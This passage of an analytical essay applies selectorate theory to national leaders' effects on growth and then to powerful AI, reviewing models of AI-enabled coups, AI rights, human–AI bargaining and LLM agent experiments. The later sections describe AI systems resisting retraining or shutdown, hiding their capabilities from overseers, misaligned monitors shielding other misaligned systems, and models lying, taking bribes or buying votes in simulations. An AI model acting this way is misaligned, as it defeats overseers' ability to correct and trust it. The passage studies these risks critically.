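Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, used the same approach to find out which leaders are better for growth. They studied more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, counting departures because of terminal illness as well as natural deaths. They found that growth fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points when a leader with a postgraduate degree departed, compared with 0.05 points for other leaders.

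A leader's degree, like a military record, is a fact that doesn't depend on hindsight. But chance decided only when these leaders left office, not which countries had educated leaders. Democracies choose highly educated leaders more often than autocracies do, so part of the effect may be due to institutions, which influence who takes office. A degree may also be a sign of ability, wealth or good connections rather than a cause of good government.

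Craig Brown used close elections to study leaders trained in economics. These leaders raised short-term growth, apparently because investors acted in anticipation of a cut in the top income tax rate. If so, leaders who need many votes still have some discretion over policy.

### How luck creates good and bad rulers

Jones and Olken's results show that some rulers are better for growth than others, but not which ones. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the contribution of every national leader since 1950. They removed the growth a country shared with its region in a given year, then divided the rest into a lasting effect of the country, an effect of the leader, and noise, which includes good and bad harvests, errors in the statistics and luck. The first three rows of the table give their estimates of how much each part varies, in percentage points of annual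 growth. The last two rows follow from the third.

| | Autocracies | Established democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between leaders | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| Standard deviation between countries | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Standard deviation of yearly noise | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Noise left in a six-year average | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Identical leaders who would seem at least 2 points better or worse than normal over six years | 33 percent | 6 percent |

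The last row shows how chance can make some rulers look better for growth than others. If all autocrats were equally good for growth and each ruled for six years, about one in six would still preside over growth at least 2 points faster than normal, and another one in six over growth at least 2 points slower. Historians could then wrongly attribute these differences to the rulers' wisdom or greed.

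Easterly and Pennings adapted a remedy from research on schoolteachers, whose pupils' test scores are also a noisy sign of how well they teach. It moves each leader's record towards the average, and moves it further when growth is noisy or the leader's time in office was short. If we leave country effects aside, the share of the record that the leader keeps is

(leader variance) / (leader variance + noise variance/T)

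where T is now the leader's years in office. For an autocrat who rules for six years, this is 1.35² / (1.35² + 5.0²/6), or 0.30. If the economy grew 3 points a year faster than expected, the best estimate of the autocrat's own contribution is only 0.9 points. A democratic leader with the same record would get credit for about 1.5 points, because growth in democracies is less noisy.

In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew each leader's true contribution to growth, judging leaders by unadjusted average growth in office produced more than twice as much error as assuming that all leaders were equally good.

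Among 646 leaders who had served at least three years, only 44 differed detectably from the average in their effect on economic growth, 26 for the better and 18 for the worse. Deng Xiaoping was not among them, because China's growth was erratic and was also fast under most other Chinese leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon were among the 18, partly because the method compares the United States with Europe, which was growing quickly at the time. Raoul Cédras had the worst score. His coup in Haiti led other countries to impose crippling trade sanctions.

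Even a detectable effect may not be the leader's own work. Emílio Médici, Brazil's military president in the early 1970s, has one of the highest scores, but many people credit the boom of those years to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. The estimates are also less reliable than Jones and Olken's in one respect, because most of these leaders did not leave office at random. When growth is 1 point lower, the chance of a change of leader rises by about half a percentage point, though simulations suggest this hardly affects the estimates.

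In both columns of the table, leaders differ more than countries do. This does not show that character matters more than institutions, because Easterly and Pennings had already removed differences between regions, some of which are institutional. They also attribute any change of institutions to the leader in office at the time.

### Do autocrats differ more than democrats?

Selectorate theorists have reason to expect that rulers under the same institutions will differ more in their behavior when their coalitions are small, because a ruler with a small coalition has a surplus to keep or spend, while a ruler with a large one has little or none.

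Growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, but the table suggests that most of the extra variation is noise. Autocracies have nearly twice as much noise as democracies, while the gap in leaders' effects, between 1.35 and 1.04, is not statistically significant. An early draft of the study, *Shrinking dictators* (2017), reported that, with some data and methods, leaders' effects varied as much in democracies as in autocracies. In the final version, Easterly and Pennings (2025) calculated the uncertainty differently and still found that leaders of non-democracies were not much more likely to stand out.

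Jones and Olken found a much sharper contrast, perhaps because they defined democracy differently. They counted any country with a Polity score above 0 as democratic, whereas Easterly and Pennings required an average above 7.5 and grouped countries that had moved in and out of democracy with the autocracies. Jones and Olken also had only 22 deaths of democratic leaders to study, so they could have missed a modest effect in democracies.

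Bad data could make the differences between autocrats look larger than they are. The economist Luis Martinez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of night-time light and concluded that autocracies overstate their growth. If some autocrats exaggerate more than others, their reported records will differ more than their real ones. Easterly and Pennings found that the list of leaders who stood out often changed when they used another source of growth data. An older version of their main source also gave smaller differences between autocrats.

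Many autocracies export oil or minerals, so a ruler whose years in office coincide with high prices can look more capable than he is. Controlling for commodity prices and wars barely changed Easterly and Pennings's results. But this is only weak evidence against the objection, because their measures of these shocks explained little of the variation in growth, perhaps because the same shock affects different countries very differently. The objection applies less to the leader-death studies, since the timing of a ruler's natural death should be unrelated to changes in commodity prices.

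If some autocrats spend the surplus on the public and others keep it, health care and education, like growth, should vary more among autocracies than among democracies. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, tested this with data on more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. They combined six ratings into a measure of how far governments serve the population's long-term interests. Some of the ratings assess how equal access to health care and education is, and whether spending goes to public goods or to particular groups.

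Whatever threshold Millemaci and colleagues chose, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies scored above it. In the 2010s, Singapore was the only autocracy among the 20 highest-scoring countries. The researchers conclude that fast growth in some autocracies probably reflects the regime's self-interest more than unusual benevolence. A ruler who takes a share of the country's income gains when that income grows, and growth can also help him stay in power.

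The advantage of democracies fits the earlier worked example, in which even the most generous ruler with a coalition of 4 leaves outsiders with less than a selfish ruler with a coalition of 20. The lack of extra variation among autocracies fits less well. Ratings for equality in health care, for instance, have a standard deviation of 1.24 among autocracies and 1.27 among democracies. Ratings of how politicians justify their decisions and respond to criticism do vary more among autocracies, but they measure the quality of debate, not what rulers do with money. Health care also depends on wealth and on decades of earlier policy, which could hide differences between current rulers.

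Growth could also vary more among autocracies than among democracies for institutional reasons. In *Electing for stability*, Millemaci and colleagues find that democracy makes a country's output less volatile, and larger swings from year to year would produce more extreme averages even if all autocrats were alike. Institutions also differ among autocracies. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) separate personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds most of the power, from institutionalised ones, where a party, legislature or other institution shares it. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4 percent in personalist ones. Growth varied more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, so the distinction doesn't account for all the extra variation. But a researcher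 who treated autocracies as one group would mistake part of an institutional difference for a difference between rulers.

### Lee Kuan Yew and Mobutu Sese Seko

Lee and Mobutu may illustrate how rulers can use discretion differently. Each governed a former colony for about three decades with little risk of losing an election. Lee's government in Singapore built public housing for most of the population and punished corrupt officials. Mobutu looted the state in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and built palaces in his home region. The growth rates that Easterly and Pennings report imply that income per head rose more than sixfold under Lee and fell by nearly two thirds under Mobutu. Both men are among the 44 leaders who stand out, with estimated contributions to growth of +2.1 percentage points a year for Lee and −2.0 for Mobutu.

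According to Bueno de Mesquita, Lee spent his surplus on the public, while Mobutu kept his. Lee is also the namesake of the "Lee thesis", the claim that autocrats can make better long-term decisions because they don't have to please voters.

However, the two men may not have had the same discretion. Blattman and colleagues cite Singapore under Lee's People's Action Party as an institutionalised autocracy and Mobutu's Zaire as a personalist one. Lee's party also had to win regular elections, although it hindered the opposition, so he probably needed more supporters than Mobutu did. A selectorate theorist could then explain much of the contrast without mentioning either man's character.

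Lee and Mobutu also had different sources of revenue. Singapore had no minerals to sell, so its government could raise money only if people worked and traded there. Mobutu could rely on copper revenue, which made Zaire vulnerable when the price collapsed in the mid-1970s. In the 2010s, about two decades after Lee stepped down as prime minister and more than a decade after Mobutu fell, Singapore scored 2.6 on Millemaci and colleagues' measure and the Democratic Republic of the Congo scored −2.1. This lasting difference may be a legacy of the two rulers, or the countries may have differed in ways that would have mattered under any ruler.

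The two countries differ in ruler, coalition, resources and location, so any one of these could account for the result. People also chose Lee and Mobutu because their records were so extreme. Many autocrats with similar institutions and resources have records that are hard to tell apart, but writers rarely compare them.

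## Dependence on people: the arguments about powerful AI

Every ruler discussed so far needed other people. Mobutu had to pay his soldiers, and he needed miners to produce the copper that paid for them. Powerful AI could weaken this dependence if a human ruler used AI systems in place of soldiers and officials, or if AI systems held power themselves. No country has yet had either kind of government, so the arguments rest on models and historical comparisons.

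### A human ruler who needs fewer people

According to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators rely on others to stay in power today, but leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. It lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition (W) shrinks. If it shrank to nothing in the earlier worked example, and revenue stayed at 100 and nobody could revolt, the ruler would need no supporters and wouldn't have to spend anything, so all 100 would be surplus.

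| Supporters needed | Outsider's payoff, selfish ruler | Outsider's payoff, wholly generous ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

A generous ruler can do slightly more for outsiders with no coalition than with a coalition of 4, because the ruler has nobody to pay off first. But the gap between the generous ruler and the selfish one grows from 0 to 10. As the coalition shrinks, the ruler's character better predicts how the ruler behaves, and coalition size stops being a useful predictor once the ruler needs nobody.

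In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect a similar change without a coup. They consider a government's dependence on the whole population rather than on an inner circle. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the army, and this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Even totalitarian governments need people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse orders or stand by while someone else overthrows the ruler. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could tax the profits from AI instead of wages. Autonomous weapons could replace many soldiers, and automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Nobody has to intend this outcome, because a state that keeps people in these jobs may fall behind rivals that don't.

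The precedent for these arguments is the rentier state, which lives on outside income such as oil revenue. Its government taxes people little, so they have less power over it, and it can use the outside income to keep elites and the army loyal. This fits the earlier evidence that South Korea and Taiwan, which had no oil, invested in schools, and that oil and aid reduced freedom mainly where the winning coalition was small.

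A country that already has a large coalition may therefore keep it when its government stops needing workers. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. But a government with oil revenue still needs soldiers, even if it relies less on taxpayers, so oil states don't show what happens when a government no longer needs people to carry guns. That need matters most if a ruler decides to ignore an election.

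A ruler with an AI army would still depend on whoever supplied its chips, electricity and software, so the coalition might change its members rather than disappear. An engineer who can alter the army's instructions may be harder to replace than a general. Selectorate theory would predict that a few such people would do very well while the government neglected everyone else. Handing out the wealth that AI produces would keep people fed but would not restore their influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then rely on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need revenue from them.

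### Whether near-total power would improve its holder

If a ruler's character matters more as the coalition shrinks, much depends on what almost unlimited power does to a person. Seth Herd gives an unusually hopeful answer in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Herd argues that people tend to behave better, and become better over time, in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances of all.

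The argument relies on this kind of power being different from any that past rulers held. A dictator whose enemies will torture him if he falls has a motive for cruelty. Flatterers mislead him, and he can enrich himself only by taking from his subjects. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could ask it for honest advice, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Even slight goodwill might then be enough to improve people's lives.

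Herd defends this view in an accompanying debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* He estimates that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic towards most others, though he accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. One commenter replies that comfort makes people complacent, since they often work on their faults only when something in their lives feels wrong. The commenter suggests that a three-year-old who got every wish from an AI would probably not grow into a good adult. Another commenter points out that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a secure dictator might reshape the culture to win admiration. Herd agrees that this worry would remain, but considers it much milder than the fear of torture. He thinks the simplest way for a ruler to become popular is to give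 people what they want.

The historical evidence offers Herd little support. The leaders whom Melnick and colleagues studied became more repressive with time in office, although they still had rivals. Leopold II was already king of a prosperous country, but he still wanted more and acquired the Congo. Another problem is that the argument is mainly about ordinary people, while a struggle for control of such an AI would favour those who want power most.

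None of this refutes a claim about rulers more secure than any in history. Herd compares such a ruler with a world in which everyone has an AI capable of seizing power. He would rather have neither, and he doesn't claim that the ruler would be safe. His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, considers all-powerful rulers the more certain danger, because defences against new weapons improve along with the weapons.

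### Law and trade instead of shared values

Some writers argue that even if AI systems hold power themselves, their learned values need not match people's, as long as the systems have reasons to cooperate. The economist Robin Hanson took this position in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarizes his view as saying that a law all parties accept matters most, and that under it people could live on retirement income from what they own. Pensioners already live this way. Courts protect their property, so they don't need the companies whose shares pay their pensions to care about them.

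In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop a detailed version of the incentives-first case. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They have in mind systems roughly as capable as people, with goals that differ from their owners'. Under present law, an owner may shut down or retrain such a system at will. The system has reason to resist, because either would prevent it from achieving its goals.

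In the model, a human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The numbers are payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

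Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against another attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

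Salib and Goldstein object that a ban on deleting AI systems would only move value from people to AI. Under the ban, people could still make the AI work for them. The AI would attack unless it got more than 1,000 from this arrangement, and people would do better to leave it alone unless they got more than 3,000. There is enough value to meet both conditions if a one-sided attack by people is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

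Trade, by contrast, creates value. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3 and leaves them able to trade again, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than any attack could bring. A single contract not to fight would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a war. Courts can enforce small contracts, and the prospect of many more such contracts gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

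Trade makes peace possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which brings 1,000, than by trading, which brings nothing. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by attacking when it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help by giving the two sides shared expectations of how each will act.

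They also leave out impatience, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were necessary. That is true only if the traders are very patient. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less today than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. To exceed 5,000, the loss per exchange must be below 0.06 percent. A loss that small is realistic if the two sides trade many times a day, but less so if each exchange is a new vaccine.

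Salib and Goldstein concede a more important limit, which is that their argument doesn't cover AI systems that need nothing from people and run no risk by attacking them, as the most capable ones might. They expect AI to reach that point later than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 10 of maintenance, while a person can do 1 of either. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each unit of maintenance it does, so it gains by trading people fewer than 10 units of research for a unit of maintenance, even though it is better at both tasks.

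### When people have too little to offer

Mohseni accepts that trade can protect people while an AI needs them, but argues that it can't replace an AI's care for them. His model gives an AI preferences only in the sense that its behaviour reliably favours some outcomes over others. People and the AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, which is worth

1 − e^(−sx)

to them, where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, which means that people can reach the same payoff with a smaller share. That share, x_h, equals 1/s.

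The AI in turn benefits from human labour and infrastructure, which need at least a share x̄ to keep functioning. Without them, it produces only a fraction θ of what the same resources could otherwise yield. This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing alone to 1 if people add nothing.

Take an AI that cares nothing for people and would lose nothing in a conflict with them. If it has all the resources but no human help, it produces θ of its potential. If it leaves people a share x that is large enough to sustain their work, it produces 1 − x. It gains from cooperation only if x is below 1 − θ, while people are better off than before AI only if x is above x_h. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

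θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Suppose that s is 4 and x̄ is 0.2. People then need a share of 0.25 to be as well off as before, which is more than the 0.2 that sustains their work, so the limit on θ is 0.75. If the AI's independence is 0.78, it will give up at most 0.22. People would get a payoff of about 0.59 from that share, less than they had before AI, even though the agreement is peaceful and both sides prefer it to conflict.

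The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition. An AI that is a thousand times more productive gains a thousand times more from human help, but it also produces a thousand times more alone. Comparative advantage therefore isn't enough to protect people. It means they add something, so θ is below 1, but what they add must also be worth more than the resources they need. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who defends the argument from comparative advantage but admits an exception. If energy can be turned into more computing power, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

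Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the AI may be the stronger bargainer. The table applies Mohseni's formulas to the same example. It assumes that the two sides have equal bargaining power and that, without an agreement, people lose half their former payoff, perhaps because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The agreed share maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement.

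| AI's independence (θ) | Value of human help, as a share of resources | Share people get | People's payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | No agreement | 0.32 |

At θ = 0.7, some agreements would leave people better off than before AI, but bargaining doesn't produce one because the AI pays only enough to keep human labour going. In this example, people fall below their former payoff once θ passes about 0.54, well short of 0.75. In selectorate theory, a coalition member's pay similarly depends on what the member could get by defecting, not on what the member's support is worth to the ruler.

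People who are easy to replace do even worse. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without an agreement. The few who control something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, can do well long after everyone else has lost out. Replaceability also produces the loyalty norm in selectorate theory.

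People can also gain leverage by threatening the AI with losses. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its potential output in a conflict, an agreement can leave people better off only if x_h is below 1 − θ + γ. Even a fully independent AI might then leave them the 0.25 they need, if γ is greater than 0.25. But the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of output as the AI grows more productive. Damage worth 30 falls from 30 percent of potential output to 3 percent when that output rises from 100 to 1,000.

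This is also Mohseni's reply to Hanson. Law restrains a powerful AI only if someone can impose a serious penalty for breaking it, and if another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's values. Supporters of Hanson's view can answer that AI systems would need the law to deal with one another, and that robbing people would make everyone's property less secure. Mohseni's main model can't test this answer because it treats all AI systems as one party. History gives some reason to doubt the answer, however. American courts enforced contracts among settlers while the government took land from Native Americans, and settlers did not generally conclude that their own farms were at risk.

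### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI neither needs people nor has anything to fear from them, it will leave them better off than before only if it gives weight to their welfare. In the model, the AI puts a weight α on people's payoff and 1 − α on its own goal. For a fully independent AI, α has to be greater than

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources. With x_h at 0.25, the minimum is 0.28 if κ is 1, 0.80 if κ is 10 and 0.98 if κ is 100. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for each unit it leaves to people, so it has to care more about them to do so.

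These numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. They also depend on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, the premise that additional resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. This premise could be false. If AI made human resources more productive as fast as it became more productive itself, the minimum in the example would stay at 0.28. Mohseni also solved the model for more than 16,000 combinations of parameters. Of these, 42 percent required a weight of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when the value didn't grow that way.

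An AI with modest goals might also have no reason to take anything from people, who would then keep what they had. Mohseni grants this but adds that people may want to be able to correct an AI as well as to be comfortable. Even an AI with a modest goal has reason to resist correction, so some care is still necessary.

### Competition among AI variants

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so an AI's values could change across generations even if no single system changed its mind. Suppose that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant, meaning one that cares about people, leaves them a share x_a, while a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Mohseni shows that misaligned variants spread if

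σq < x_a

If aligned variants leave people 0.25 and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, a penalty of 40 percent takes 0.2 from a misaligned variant on average, which is too little to stop it from spreading. A penalty of 80 percent takes 0.4, which is enough.

The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned systems. With the 80 percent penalty, misaligned variants die out if they start below 37.5 percent of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

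This resembles the earlier example of ruthless officials and promotion. But AI systems probably don't spread this way today. They own nothing, and a variant spreads because a developer chooses to copy it and customers choose to use it. Mohseni counts those choices as sanctions too, and accepts that such selection is more like breeding dogs than evolution in the wild. Developers and customers can favour considerate systems if they can recognize them, but they may also favour whichever system makes the most money.

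Property rights could make the assumption more realistic. If AI systems could own what they earned and buy computing power to run more copies of themselves, those that gave less away would have more to spend on copying. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might therefore reduce the risk of conflict with the first generation of such systems but strengthen the selection pressure on later ones.

### What the model takes for granted

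The argument depends on AI systems becoming more independent as they become more capable, which Mohseni assumes rather than derives. This would happen if AI could do all human work and robots could build and power computers. New tasks that only people can do would delay that independence, perhaps indefinitely. Researchers can track AI's dependence on people, unlike a ruler's character, by measuring how much of the supply of chips, electricity and repairs still requires people.

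Past cases illustrate the danger but don't prove it. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But people, unlike horses, still have votes, property and lawyers, and can use them before they lose their leverage. Mohseni suggests doing so early, because a stronger AI can demand better terms later. The challenger in selectorate theory faces the same difficulty from the other side, as the one who can't make binding promises.

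The model is more optimistic than it looks because it treats humanity as a single party. Workers would have to withhold their labour together, and Kaire's account of divided insiders shows how hard it can be for even a few generals and ministers to act together. Treating the AI as a party may be a mistake in the other direction. If the AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, a human ruler who needs almost nobody, and α measures how much that ruler cares about everyone else.

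### Where the comparison with rulers breaks down

Every human ruler has depended on a coalition, however small, because even the most secure dictator sleeps, falls ill and needs guards. An AI that ran its own power stations, factories and weapons could be the first ruler without one. Predicting its behaviour from that of dictators would therefore mean extrapolating beyond all the historical cases.

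A ruler's supporters are also separate people who can betray the ruler one at a time. Copies of an AI may have the same goals and act together, which is why Salib and Goldstein model them as one actor. A government made up of such copies might not have to satisfy an inner circle or fear coups. A human ruler with an army of copies would face a different risk, because a hidden loyalty to someone else could affect every soldier at once. Copies could still develop different goals if their owners gave them different instructions or memories.

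The largest difference between an AI and a human ruler is that a developer tries to shape the AI's values before giving it any authority, whereas voters and generals can only choose among the candidates available to them. Institutions and character are therefore harder to separate in AI than in politicians, since a company's incentives influence which values it tries to instil. Selectorate theory's basic assumption, that rulers want to stay in power, also depends on design in an AI's case. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation, just as a reformer has a reason to stay in office, but training might produce a system that accepts replacement.

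AI systems are also much easier to study than rulers like Leopold II, because researchers can place copies of the same AI under different rules as often as they like. But an AI's behavior in tests may differ from its behavior in power. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to hide its ability whether or not it cares about them.

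## Experiments that give AI agents authority and change the rules

Several studies from 2026 place language models in simulated governments, workplaces and markets, with no real money or power at stake. They vary both the rules and the model. In a typical experiment, a prompt gives a language model its role, the rules and the current situation, and the model replies with a message or a move. Ordinary software or another language model then determines what happens next.

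If incentives predict conduct better than learned values do, changing the rules should matter more than changing the model.

### Governments staffed by language models

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru had language models play every institution in a simulated government, from the treasury to the courts, in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026). They tested six models under three systems: a "communist" one that concentrated executive power, a "socialist" one that combined an elected parliament with a planning commission and a labour council, and a "federal" one that separated the branches of government. Another language model then searched the transcripts, and a run counted as corrupt if at least one passage contained a serious enough case of bribery, theft, fraud, favouritism or similar abuse. The table shows the percentage of corrupt runs. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba,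 and their sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 42 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100 | 80 | 100 | 93 |
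| Average | 74 | 57 | 72 | 68 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the model, except for models that are corrupt almost every time. Their figures support this only for a narrow choice of models. With only GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages for the three systems span 36 percentage points, and the two models' averages differ by 26. With all six models, the averages span 18 points across systems and 77 across models. Without the two largest Qwen models, which were corrupt in nearly every run, the range is still wider across models (57 points) than across systems (21 points).

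A span also tends to be wider when there are more categories, so comparing three systems with two models tends to overstate the effect of the systems relative to the models. The standard deviation of the averages is less sensitive to the number of categories. For GPT-5 mini and Claude, it is nearly the same between systems (19 points) as between models (18). For all six models, it is 10 points between systems and 29 between models.

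The ranking of the systems also varies by model. GPT-5 mini was corrupt most often under the communist system and Claude under the federal one, while the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model was corrupt least often under the federal one. Someone who tested only GPT-5 mini would therefore prefer separated powers to central planning, but testing only Claude would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each figure comes from 10 runs, except GPT-5 mini's, which come from 8, 10 and 12 runs. If two systems both had a true corruption rate of 50 percent, their results over 10 runs each would differ by 20 points or more about half the time. Claude's 60 percent under the federal system is compatible with a true rate from 26 to 88 percent.

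The counting method is another problem. A single flagged passage makes a whole run count as corrupt, so longer transcripts are more likely to be counted. If every passage had a 0.5 percent chance of being flagged, a run of 100 passages would count as corrupt 39 percent of the time and a run of 200 passages 63 percent. The three systems had 21, 23 and 28 institutions, so their transcripts may well have differed in length. Human annotators rejected about 18 percent of the judge's flags in a sample and found that it had missed about a quarter of the corrupt passages. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru therefore consider their rates conservative, but a single false flag can be enough to classify a run as corrupt.

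They also suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm any institutional safeguard. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, had the lowest corruption rate of the six models. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation for the differences in corruption rates than capability is.

### A manager who can punish

The Hierarchical Game gives one agent power over others in a simpler setting. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave each of five agents 20 tokens a round and let them contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent's payoff is

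20 − c + 1.6C/5

where c is the agent's own contribution and C is the total. A contributor gets back only 0.32 of each token. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens. If one agent contributes nothing while the rest contribute everything, the free-rider gets 45.6 and the others 25.6.

In some versions, a manager sees every contribution and can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from another agent, and each token spent on rewards gives another agent 3. A worker earns 13.6 tokens more by contributing nothing than by contributing 20, so the manager must spend about 4.5 tokens on punishment to make free-riding unprofitable for one worker. The punishment budget is enough to do this for two free-riders but not for four.

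The agents were prompted to maximise their own earnings. In groups of identical models with no manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed something in almost every turn, Grok 3 in 16 percent of turns, and Qwen Plus never. Under a manager, Grok contributed in every turn, which Seyedin and colleagues attribute to the threat of punishment. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95 percent and its average contribution to 19 tokens, so the presence of a manager explains little of the increase.

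Qwen's rate was 62 percent with messages alone and between 56 and 76 percent in the experiment comparing kinds of manager. It also kept lying under managers, with 13 to 33 percent of its promises differing substantially from what it then contributed. Whether punishments were public or anonymous made almost no difference to Qwen, but Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never lied when punishments were public and lied 2 to 4 percent of the time when they were anonymous.

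Small differences like these deserve little weight, because two of the experiments had very different results under the same conditions, with no manager and no messages. DeepSeek V3 contributed in 64 percent of turns in the first and 97 percent in the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 percent and then 55.5 percent. Groups of Qwen under an elected manager also did better, at 88.5 percent, in an experiment whose prompt added only that the other players might be human or AI.

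Every five rounds the agents elected a manager, and whoever had the most votes won. This is fairly close to the game in selectorate theory, because a candidate needs only a few votes and can repay those voters privately from the reward budget. When the manager had no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 turns. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, their rates rose to 24 and 26, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also made offers, at 7, 4 and 1, while GPT-4o still made none.

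Paying agents for holding office therefore seems to encourage vote-buying, but some of these deals look harmless. In one example, Claude asks for a vote and promises to reward agents who cooperate, which would be an ordinary campaign speech in a human election. The researchers had not checked their classification of private messages against human judgement. The agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

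Elections rarely replaced the manager. Groups of identical models kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in 4 of 48. Choosing winners at random would have changed the manager in about four elections in five. Seyedin and colleagues interpret this as a failure of accountability, in which challengers split the opposition vote. However, the mixed groups were contributing in at least 99 percent of turns, so voters had little reason to replace the manager. Testing accountability would require a manager who steals or neglects the group.

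Workers' contributions also depended on which model was the manager when the manager's powers stayed the same. Claude workers contributed in every turn under a Qwen manager but gave only 10 tokens, compared with almost 20 under Grok. Groups of Qwen workers averaged about 13 tokens under GPT-4o and 18 or 19 under Claude or Grok. The managers in these mixed pairings never punished or rewarded anyone, so they must have influenced the workers by example, by what they said, or by the possibility of punishment. Each pairing had only two runs.

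### Kings who ruin their own kingdoms

The manager in the Hierarchical Game can lose an election. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), nobody can remove the ruler, which makes it like the government with no winning coalition in the previous section. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120 again, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent that takes z dollars receives

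z/3 + (what remains)/4

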